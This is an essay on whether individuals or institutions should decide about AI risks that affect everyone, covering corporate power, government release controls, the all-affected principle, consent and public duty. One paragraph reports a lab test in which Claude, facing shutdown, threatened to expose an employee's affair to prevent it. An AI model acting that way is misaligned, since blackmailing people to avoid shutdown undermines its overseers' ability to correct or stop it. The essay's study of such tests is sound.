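# Who is responsible for deciding how to respond to AI risks that affect everyone: individuals or institutions?

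## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

Some of the risks from advanced AI would fall on everyone, including people who have never used it, yet a few companies and governments decide how much of that risk to run. Whether they should is a question of responsibility, which covers who has the right to make such a decision, who has a duty to make it, and whether an ordinary person may leave it to somebody else. In November 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026).

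Three months later, Amodei said in a podcast interview that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (covered in Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026). His admission doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Nobody elects bridge engineers either, though they work to codes that public bodies adopt. Whether there is a problem depends largely on what the unelected people are deciding.

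### Risks that would fall on everyone

The two dangers that matter most here are loss of control and mass-casualty weapons. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. The weapons danger is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, weapons as misuse, and harms such as mass job losses as "systemic" risks, according to the summary in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Job losses would be widespread but uneven, and a retired person might hardly notice them, whereas an engineered epidemic would reach even people who had never used a chatbot.

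Prominent researchers disagree about how likely these risks are. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has warned that AI will be able to outsmart and control humans, perhaps within a decade. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to Anthropic's report of a largely automated cyberattack by accusing people who wanted "regulatory capture" of scaring everyone with "dubious studies". Rogelberg gives both views, but LeCun was questioning motives and a report about one cyberattack, which mostly doesn't address Hinton's longer-term worry.

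In a laboratory test that CBS News described in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a made-up company. Claude found messages showing that it was about to be shut down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic says that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same, and that Claude stopped after some changes. Tests like this show that a model can behave this way when engineers build a situation that leaves it few options, but they don't measure the probability that anyone will lose control of a real system, so whoever decides about these risks has to do it without an agreed number.

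A shared boiler can pose much the same problem. Ten households live above the gas boiler that heats their homes, and an engineer finds a crack in its flue, the pipe that carries the fumes outside. She thinks carbon monoxide could reach the bedrooms this winter. A second engineer thinks the crack is decades old and harmless. It is January, and everyone wants heating. A woman on the ground floor has the only key to the boiler room because she happened to be at home when the fitters came. She also runs a small laundry that uses the boiler's hot water.

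### The three decisions

"What should we do about the boiler?" is really three questions, and so is "what should we do about AI?"

The residents have to decide how much risk is acceptable, meaning the highest probability of a given harm they will allow in return for a given benefit. They might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a poisoning to have heat for the winter, but not to make laundry slightly cheaper. With AI, the benefit and the harm can come from the same ability, so somebody has to weigh one against the other. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous uses, told CBS News that a capability that helps make a biological weapon usually helps make vaccines too.

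As of December 2026, AI companies mostly decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any US statute sets a maximum. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but does so using classified tests of their ability at cyber operations, which don't measure the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model over an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or $1 billion in damage, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Even that bill gives no figure for how likely the harm must be.

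Which measures to take is a separate decision. Two residents could agree on how much danger they'll accept and still argue over whether to fit alarms, patch the flue or buy a new boiler. AI companies choose most of their own measures too, and Anthropic's account of its model Claude Fable 5 describes in some detail how it did so. The company was worried about "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Before launch, it spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, monitored use, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

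Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that these measures made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Although this was part of a discussion of safeguards, it is a claim about how much risk is acceptable. It is also a rather weak standard, because the comparison is reassuring only if the existing models are safe enough. If every company reasons this way, the risk from models already released becomes the limit for new ones.

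The third decision is whether to train a particular system and then whether to release it. For the residents, the equivalent is whether to light the boiler tonight. The company again decides first, and it may hold a model back, as Anthropic did when it initially offered Mythos only to selected users. But governments have more power over release than over the other two decisions.

### Who can legally stop an AI system?

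The European Union has the clearest written power. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of risk across the Union. The article does not give it the power to order a provider to stop training. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and a provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In its guidance, the Commission calls technical talks with companies its first tool of choice, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, expects it to use formal powers only where talks fail.

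In the United States, decisions about AI risk are now made differently in practice than in law. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026, but the White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, telephoned him (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). The draft included a voluntary review period of 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June shortened this to at most 30 days, kept it voluntary, and said the section could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part.

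Ten days later the government stopped two models anyway. A letter that reached Anthropic on 12 June barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak it believed was behind the order had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and the government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Officials had regularly used such letters for chip sales to China, but never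 this broadly. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, according to Bove in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Other companies presumably noticed. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's piece, also wrote *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which noted in October that the administration had still not published its "voluntary" framework. Hashim, Irwin and Ford described the arrangement similarly in December, writing in *The strongest AI bills yet*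 (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The administration may lack the legal authority to do this. Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that it cannot make vetting compulsory, and Just Security expected courts to stop any permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. Export control law provides some basis for restricting foreigners' access, but it is an odd basis for deciding what Americans may use. Three bills before Congress would create an explicit power to block dangerous models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so developers there have to disclose information rather than ask permission.

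China required checks before release earlier than either. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. Regulators can also order a provider to suspend a service. Much of the assessment concerns illegal or politically unwelcome content, which has little to do with losing control of a model. The measures also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public.

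None of these laws clearly empowers a government to stop a domestic company from training a model. The closest measure is a US rule from November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which applies to exports. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, to hinder those companies from training advanced models. The lack of a clear domestic power over training matters because a company could lose control of a system before releasing it. The company can train the system and use it internally before anyone with a legal veto over its release has a reason to look at it.

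### May, must and blame

Knowing who can stop a model doesn't settle who is responsible for it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or prevent it. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for what has happened. Authority to decide is the right to settle a question in a way that others ought to accept, which is different from power. The keyholder has the power to run the boiler all winter, but it doesn't follow that her neighbours ought to accept it if she does.

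Suppose a building's lease gives decisions about the gas boiler to a meeting of all the residents, and at three in the morning the carbon monoxide alarm goes off. The meeting may decide whether the building keeps a gas boiler, but the keyholder must decide what happens in the next five minutes, because nobody else can get in. The blame may belong to a fitter who skipped the flue test six years ago and has since retired, and who now has no say over the boiler and no way to fix it. These roles can overlap. If the keyholder hears the alarm and goes back to sleep, she also deserves a good share of the blame.

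Trump's June order divides responsibility in a similar way. A developer may decide whether to show the government a new model before release. Federal agencies must strengthen their own computer defences, in several cases within 30 days. The Attorney General is to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which puts the blame on the criminal. Someone could disagree with one of these assignments, perhaps because a developer who releases a dangerous model deserves some blame too, and still accept the others.

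People can also hand decisions over, in better and worse ways. People who delegate a decision keep the power and the duty to check, correct and replace whoever makes it, while people who abdicate keep no check on that person. The residents have delegated if they elect a boiler committee, read its reports and vote it out when it fails, but they have abdicated if they never ask who has the key, even if the keyholder turns out to be careful.

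Amodei's "no one" makes it hard to call the companies' position delegation, since the public never gave them the decision and has no procedure for replacing them. Voters chose the president and can choose another, but they can't check a framework that the administration won't publish. The public has abdicated only if the decision was the public's in the first place, and anyone who objects to how those in control use their position would first have to show that they have a stake in the decision.

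## Does a risk to everyone give everyone a right to a say?

Anyone who could die because of a decision has a stake in it. It is less obvious that this gives them a right to a say, though many people talk as if it does. At a summit in Delhi in early 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* agreed with him and argued for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

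Such demands draw on an old maxim, that what touches all should be decided by all. Political theorists call the modern version the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision is entitled to a say in it. If this principle is sound, AI should not be left to a few companies, because they are taking a risk with everyone's life and everyone should have a say. But people have used the maxim for very different purposes, and the modern principle is hard to state without giving everyone a vote on everything.

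### From Roman guardians to modern democracy

The maxim comes from Roman private law. Under a rule in the emperor Justinian's Codex, a sixth-century collection of laws, what touched all "similarly" needed the approval of all. Liberty Fund (2015) explains that the rule applied when a child, or a person under a disability, had several guardians, and "all" meant those guardians. Every guardian had to take part, but the child had no say, despite presumably having the most to lose.

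Medieval church lawyers applied the maxim beyond this setting, and in 1298 Pope Boniface VIII included it in a list of general legal rules. Gaines Post (1946), in *A Romano-Canonical Maxim, ‘quod omnes tangit,’ in Bracton*, argues that the maxim influenced Bracton, a thirteenth-century English law book, and that this may help explain why it appeared in royal writs summoning representatives to Parliament. The kings of England and France wanted extraordinary taxes and support in their quarrels with Boniface, and both required the consent of nobles, prelates and communities of lesser free men. Once the representatives agreed, their consent bound the people at home, including those who did not want to pay.

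For much of the maxim's history, "approved by all" meant that a few people approved something on behalf of the rest. Its age therefore does little to support a worldwide vote on AI or a personal veto. The word "similarly", which people usually drop when they quote the maxim, supports that case better, because human extinction would affect everyone in much the same way, whereas a tax falls harder on some than on others.

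The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern wording: everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) reports that Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately began listing its difficulties. People in one city might have a stake in its schools but not in its zoning, so the electorate would have to change from one vote to the next. People who paid more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his own people should vote in US elections because those elections mattered so much to them.

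### Who counts as affected?

The philosopher Robert Goodin in effect took the friend's side in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), and he restated his argument in *Democratically Binding* (2011). His argument is based on a problem with the word "affected".

Suppose the residents with the cracked flue wonder whether to invite the family next door to their meeting. Fumes might get through the shared wall, but only if the residents light the boiler. So they can't tell whether the family is affected until they have decided, and they can't properly decide until they know who belongs at the meeting. They can solve this by inviting everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. They must also include people with a stake in options that aren't on the list. Otherwise, the keyholder could exclude an awkward neighbour by removing the option that concerned him.

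Goodin therefore applies the principle to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. That includes almost everyone on Earth for almost every decision, so his ideal is a worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He isn't troubled by including people with nothing at stake because, he argues, if they vote purely on their interests, they will vote at random and make no difference to the result. But real voters often hold strong views on matters that don't affect them, such as whom strangers may marry, and Goodin concedes that non-random votes would be a cause for concern. He also concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible and, given how little people feel for distant strangers, perhaps undesirable for now.

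A worldwide vote would be absurd for most decisions, but the worst AI risks threaten everyone, so even a narrow version of the principle that affected people should have a say would include everyone. Mark Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, limits the principle to people's interests in developing and governing their own lives, and gives more influence to those with more at stake. Extinction would affect these interests for everyone, since people must be alive to develop or govern their lives. Having a say on AI also doesn't require having a say on everything else. David Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that who decides can't be settled separately from which issues they decide and for whom. Eight billion people could therefore have a say over the maximum acceptable probability of extinction while cities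 still decide their own zoning.

A more basic objection is that being affected doesn't entitle anyone to decide. Laura Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, uses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a woman's rejected suitors may be miserable for years but don't get a vote on whom she marries. Valentini separates who should make a decision from how they should make it. The woman should be sensitive to her suitors' feelings, but the choice is still hers. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* rejects five reasons why being affected might bring a right to be included, among them self-government and fairness.

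The suitors are a poor model for AI risk because a rejected suitor loses the chance of something he had no right to, while someone who dies because a company lost control of a model loses their life, which the company had no right to risk. Warren makes the related reply that giving the suitors a vote would override the woman's control of her own life, which is the kind of control democracy is meant to protect. A company's freedom to run its own affairs doesn't include endangering everyone else.

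This gives people a claim against the company, but that might be a claim to protection rather than a vote. Anna Stilz, whose criticism Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority such as the Navajo in the United States may lack the votes to defend its interests. A person who mainly wants to stay alive might prefer a firm legal limit on risk to one vote among eight billion. But somebody has to choose the limit. Few people would forbid every risk to others, however tiny, so the choice depends on how much people value the benefits and fear the harm. It is hard to see why a few people's values should settle that for everyone. This seems to be the best argument for giving everyone a say, and it is much stronger for setting the acceptable level of risk than for choosing safeguards, which is largely a technical matter.

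### Foreigners

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which only those subject to a decision get a say in it. Valentini notes that being "subject" can mean being forced to act by the threat of penalties or being given authoritative commands. In either sense, the principle helps explain why citizens have votes that people abroad don't, since citizens must obey the laws. But it doesn't fully fit existing practice, because a foreigner living in California must obey the state's laws and can't vote for the people who make them. Andrić (2020) raises cases of this kind in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*

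When OpenAI releases a model, it exposes people to whatever the model may do, but it doesn't command them to do anything or threaten them with a penalty, so the principle oddly gives the public no claim to a say in the release. Americans have an indirect claim through the laws that Congress makes for OpenAI, but Kenyans don't even have that, though an engineered epidemic could kill them just as easily. Even the foreigners whom the US government shut out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June may not have been "subject" to the order in the required sense, since the letter went to Anthropic.

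Fung and Gray use an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texas billionaire cools the planet by shooting sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. The all-subjected principle gives foreigners no claim to a say, because the billionaire doesn't give them any orders. In the novel, their governments send spies, and one sends soldiers. Warren complains that the principle is tidy but not relevant enough, because even powerful states no longer control everything that matters to their citizens' self-government. He is surely right about dangers that cross borders.

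Stilz has the opposite worry, that a group with shared values and priorities can't govern itself if outsiders who don't share them influence its decisions. This is a fair objection to letting Kenyans vote on American schools, but a weak one when an American decision might kill Kenyans, because a people's right to govern itself doesn't include a right to endanger everyone else. Foreigners also wouldn't need a vote in American elections to be heard. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity and independent of both AI companies and national governments.

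### People who don't exist yet

Future people can't vote either, and no reform will change that. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised". Parents can look after the interests of young children, but this kind of guardianship weakens over the generations. If everyone has two children and a new generation arrives every 30 years, Goodin calculates that after 300 years each person will have 256 descendants in the latest generation. (The correct figure is 1,024, which strengthens his point.) Nobody can feel special responsibility for that many strangers, each of whom has just as many other ancestors with the same responsibility. Goodin therefore favors legal duties toward future people, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when a government breaks them. In his view, a majority that ignored those duties would be acting undemocratically even if it had won the vote.

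Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving out people who live several generations from now doesn't breach the all-affected principle, because we can't affect them. A familiar argument supports a similar claim, though his sounds plainly false. A big enough decision changes who meets whom, and so which people are born. People born centuries later can't complain that a different decision would have been better for them, because they wouldn't have existed under that decision, and if AI caused extinction, there would be nobody to complain.

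If loss of control over AI didn't kill everyone, the survivors and their grandchildren might live under systems they couldn't switch off, whatever they voted for. Goodin holds that one electorate must not bind the next, since the next is equally entitled to make its own laws. This principle is a stronger reason for caution than any guess about how people not yet born would vote.

### Why not ask for everyone's consent?

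A right to a say is weaker than a right to consent. Someone with a say can be outvoted and still bear the risk, whereas a patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it. For a risk of death, consent seems the more fitting standard.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a taxi held up at a drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, had even more reason to hold back than the driver. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, billions of lives were at stake rather than four, and the driver had at least asked the passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but we can infer little from that about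 whether the risk was acceptable, since the taxi would also land safely 99 times in 100.

Even so, Häggström doesn't demand everyone's individual consent, because of a problem he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person may veto a project that puts them at risk, one objector can stop it, and hardly any large project will go ahead. Without a veto, people have no right to opt out of the risk, so Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for what they are offered.

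A further problem with a universal veto is that it works only where doing nothing is safe for everyone. Suppose each of the ten households may veto any course that endangers it. A man on the third floor vetoes lighting the boiler because of the fumes, and a couple with a newborn veto leaving it off because of the cold. Together they have ruled out both options. Doing nothing is also unsafe for some people in the case of vaccines, and perhaps AI.

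Häggström asks for democratic collective consent instead. This would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood that risk, and in August 2025 he saw neither. He thinks people deserve a say even if no catastrophe happens, because the companies' plans would transform every part of the labour market.

It is generous to call the result of an election "consent", because the losing side hasn't agreed to anything. Häggström therefore still faces Hansson's difficulty. He accepts that some people will bear the risk unwillingly and asks for a fair way of deciding when they must. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who should get to vote. He wants strict regulation first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and binding international agreements soon afterwards. American voters can accept a risk for themselves, but it isn't clear how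 they could accept one on behalf of Swedes.

### What would people be agreeing to?

Suppose people voted on whether a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable. They would need to know whether that meant 2% in total or 2% each time.

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them. Häggström says only that his own is far above 10⁻³⁰, a risk too small to care about, and far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He admits that others would dispute that judgement, but he thinks it is up to developers to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

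Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against allowing that much risk for each release. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is also acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Humanity's chance of surviving *n* such releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after 10 releases and falls below 50% after 35. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting each release to about 0.058%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

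This calculation assumes the releases are independent, which they may not be. The 2% might mostly reflect doubt about whether one general way of building models is dangerous. In that case, ten safe releases would be some evidence that it isn't, and the total risk would grow more slowly. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could rise. Either way, a person who accepts a 2% risk once hasn't accepted it 35 times. A public decision would have to set a limit on the total risk, and somebody would have to track that total. A company that compares its new model with the models already on sale, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, isn't tracking it.

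### Haven't people already agreed by using it?

ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Some people take numbers like this as consent, arguing that if the public objected to what AI companies are doing, it would stop using their products.

But a passenger who gets into a taxi hasn't agreed to let the driver jump the bridge. Many AI users know little about the risks, and some use it only because they fear falling behind at work. Even a well-informed enthusiast has accepted only the current product, not the company's attempt to build something far more powerful. The roughly seven billion people who don't use ChatGPT in a given month bear the risk too. Since nobody can escape it by refusing the product, using the product can hardly count as accepting it.

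It doesn't follow that the companies needed permission to sell chatbots. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted them, but bicycle makers didn't ask people whether they wanted bicycles either. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley explains why this kind of complaint can be dangerous. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want a mosque, and they will probably lose the vote. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy, in which the majority forces its idea of a good life on everyone. He prefers pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values all have some control over their government and can't impose their values on each other. If a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't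 care, he thinks it should stay on sale.

This is a good reply to much of the opposition to AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they don't see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. On Masley's view, that dislike wouldn't be enough to justify a ban. But he doesn't extend the argument to catastrophe. He worries about existential risks that citizens "never signed up for", and he thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons. Unlike a mosque, which doesn't endanger the Catholics, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon puts other people in danger. Mass unemployment is a harder case because it wouldn't kill bystanders but could take away the lives they had chosen, which is the sort of thing pluralists want to protect.

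### Nobody voted on electricity

No one held a vote on the printing press or the telegraph, and most people are glad they were invented. By the same reasoning, AI may not need a public vote either.

The better explanation for why the whole of society wasn't consulted about the printing press is that it couldn't kill everyone, though such consultation was also close to impossible before mass communications. Governments have sometimes acted together when they saw much larger dangers, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. These were agreements between governments rather than popular votes, and they came after the weapons existed, so they are only partial precedents for consulting everyone in advance.

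The Manhattan Project is a precedent for taking a risk that affects everyone without asking them. Some of its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but thought it very unlikely. Häggström recounts that the project tested the bomb in July 1945, and that a report on the question, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The physicists were right. But if the world had a claim to a say in 1945, ignoring it then doesn't weaken a similar claim now.

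### Delay also costs lives

About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could cure many of the diseases that kill them, a pause for public debate might lead to millions of deaths, and the people who asked for the debate would be accountable for those deaths.

Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on how large the risk is and how many deaths AI could prevent. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. If AI could prevent one death in ten, it would save six million people a year, and a delay that removed the 2% risk entirely would save more lives than it lost even if it lasted 26 years. If AI could prevent every death, the delay would stop being worthwhile before the end of the third year. This crude arithmetic ignores future generations, counts an old person's death the same as a child's, and assumes that the delay would remove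 the risk. Still, it shows why two reasonable people who both care about saving lives could disagree about a pause.

Their disagreement is about what to decide, not about who should decide it. A woman with cancer who might live if AI came sooner has as much at stake in a delay as her healthy neighbour has in a reckless release. That is a reason to hear both of them, but not to let a company choose for them.

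The objection has more force against slow ways of asking. Noema's article says that, with a few years to spare, the right course would be face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be time, it proposes starting with a worldwide online consultation through the AI platforms that already reach enough people. That would be fast, but the companies would be running the survey on their own conduct. Even if a billion people received the survey, most might ignore it, as they would be entitled to do unless a right to a say also brings a duty to use it.

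## Is everyone supposed to be making the decision?

Most rights don't bring a duty to use them. A woman with a right to marry may stay single, and a man with a right to publish his poems may do everyone a kindness and keep them in a drawer. But some people who want the public to have a say on AI talk as if the public were neglecting a job. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody is deciding about AI risk now, and people who stay silent let that decision stand.
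2. Everyone bears the result, so everyone is entitled to a say.
3. In a society that governs itself, experts and officials act on the public's behalf and don't own the decision.
4. They can follow the public or answer to it only if people form judgements and express them.

So each capable adult has a duty to judge the matter and act on that judgement. Different writers have defended different steps of this argument, but most of them ask for much less than the conclusion requires.

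### Does silence let the decision stand?

The companies' choices stand unless somebody stops them, and stopping them may get harder. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are in effect writing a new constitution for American life, because AI is becoming the means by which citizens read, deliberate and decide. The comparison is a bit overstated, since Congress can regulate a chatbot without a constitutional amendment. A warning from the political theorist Langdon Winner, quoted in Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism*, fits better. Winner thought that once a technology is entrenched, people who can't accept its demands get a reputation as "dreamers and fools". People who wait for clearer facts before objecting may find that fewer of the companies' choices can still be changed.

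Still, people are at fault for letting a decision stand only if they know about it. If a resident hears that the keyholder will light the cracked boiler tonight and goes to bed, she has let her do it, but a resident who never heard about the crack has not. Daily Maverick quotes a podcast guest who says that the heads of the top AI companies would accept a 20% chance of human extinction, and who then asks whether eight billion people know this. In February, Alfour (2026) wrote in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most laypeople and policymakers had never heard of the extinction risk. If that was right, most of the silence at the time was due to ignorance.

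In September, it became harder to claim ignorance about AI risk. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Weeks of headlines followed. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other, but even a reader who disagreed with his whole article would know that a decision was under way.

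### Whose decision is it?

Freese (2026), in *If the Risk Is Social, the Decision Cannot Remain Private*, accepts that companies have many rights over the models they own, but denies that a company may set the level of risk for everybody else. A company can keep much of the gain from moving quickly while workers, governments and the public absorb part of the loss. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, makes the more modest claim that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies deserve a voice in where AI belongs. Both claims give people a right to a say, much as the all-affected principle does, but don't require them to do anything.

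The public's role comes from the idea that officials and experts are its agents. The Dominion Post's *The societal disruption of artificial intelligence* argues that a functioning democracy shouldn't let "a room of computer scientists" make decisions that could do irreversible harm. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy should have the keys*, wants people to take control from a handful of companies, though her main subject is an economy that she thinks no longer works for ordinary families. John Locke made a more careful version of the argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He described government as a trust and argued that the people should judge whether the trustees had kept to its terms, because whoever appoints a deputy is the one to say whether the deputy has done well. If Locke is right, a public that never judges its officials is accepting them as rulers rather than treating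 them as trustees.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) explains how public judgement might change what governments do. He says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they don't yet treat it as extremely important, and politicians can tell. He argues that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, so each warning from a constituent removes an excuse. Wiblin also thinks the US government could stop a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without much difficulty if that were its top priority. Only a few thousand people have the expertise, and the computers come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known addresses.

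Officials can also know what the public wants and ignore it. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, thinks Americans clearly want regulation. He describes how Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put a call from President Trump on speaker while on stage at a conference in September. Trump told the audience that the robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". So public judgement may be necessary for officials to answer to the public, but it isn't sufficient.

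The conclusion also doesn't follow from the last premise, because officials may need the public's judgement without needing everybody's. A boiler committee can learn from three residents that the building is cold, without hearing from the other seven households. Similarly, opinion polls use a thousand people to represent a country.

Fairness and the need for representative views partly close the gap. If the committee needs some residents to read the engineers' reports, and the same retired couple does it every year while everyone else enjoys the heating, the others are taking advantage of them. Volunteers are also rarely typical. If only the three coldest households ever write, the committee will believe that everyone is that cold. These considerations give each person a share in a common task, but not a duty to settle the whole question personally. The size of that share depends on what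 "judge" means.

### A juror, a patient and a passenger

The idea that everyone should make the decision could mean that each person must reach a verdict on the risk itself, as jurors do in a trial. It could also mean that each person must judge whom to trust with the risk and keep checking on them, as patients do with doctors. Or people could get on with their lives, like train passengers, and have a duty to step in only if those in charge fail.

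A juror has to reach her own verdict. She can't vote guilty just because another juror seems clever, or abstain because the forensic science is hard. The court makes this possible by picking a dozen people, taking them away from their jobs for days, making both sides present their evidence, and having a judge explain the law. Nobody thinks the rest of the town has a duty to reach a verdict too, and most of us would be alarmed if they tried to reach one based on newspaper reports.

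So the juror is a good model for having a few people judge on behalf of the rest. The global citizens' assembly that Landemore proposes would do roughly this for AI. If it worked, people outside it would have much less need to reach their own verdicts.

It also matters what people are asked to decide. *Should we build ASI*, an online thought experiment, describes a global vote on building artificial superintelligence, with a 90% chance of utopia, in which every disease is cured, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Almost any adult can answer that question because they are given the odds. Real voters would need a source for the odds, and experts disagree about them. It seems unreasonable to demand that a bus driver work out the probability of extinction, but much less so to ask what probability he would accept, since that depends on his own values.

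Campaigners sometimes ask the public to judge AI risk without giving them the information to do so. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, launched a video advertisement so that people could see "what they're being signed up for" and say no. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the video gave no reason to think superintelligence would kill anyone, and that neither the video nor the website defined the term. Noema makes a similar complaint about the forecast "Europe 2031", saying that it treats the public at best as an audience to mobilise behind a plan that officials and executives have already made. Someone who looks into AI risk and decides it is worth running has fulfilled the duty to judge as fully as someone who says no.

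A patient facing heart surgery leaves the decision about where to cut to the surgeon. She finds out whether the surgeon is qualified, asks what could go wrong, perhaps gets a second opinion, and decides whether the risk is worth it. Delegating this way takes an afternoon or two and doesn't require a medical degree. But she is an imperfect model because she is free to skip all of it. Signing the form unread because hospitals frighten her would be foolish, but mostly her own business.

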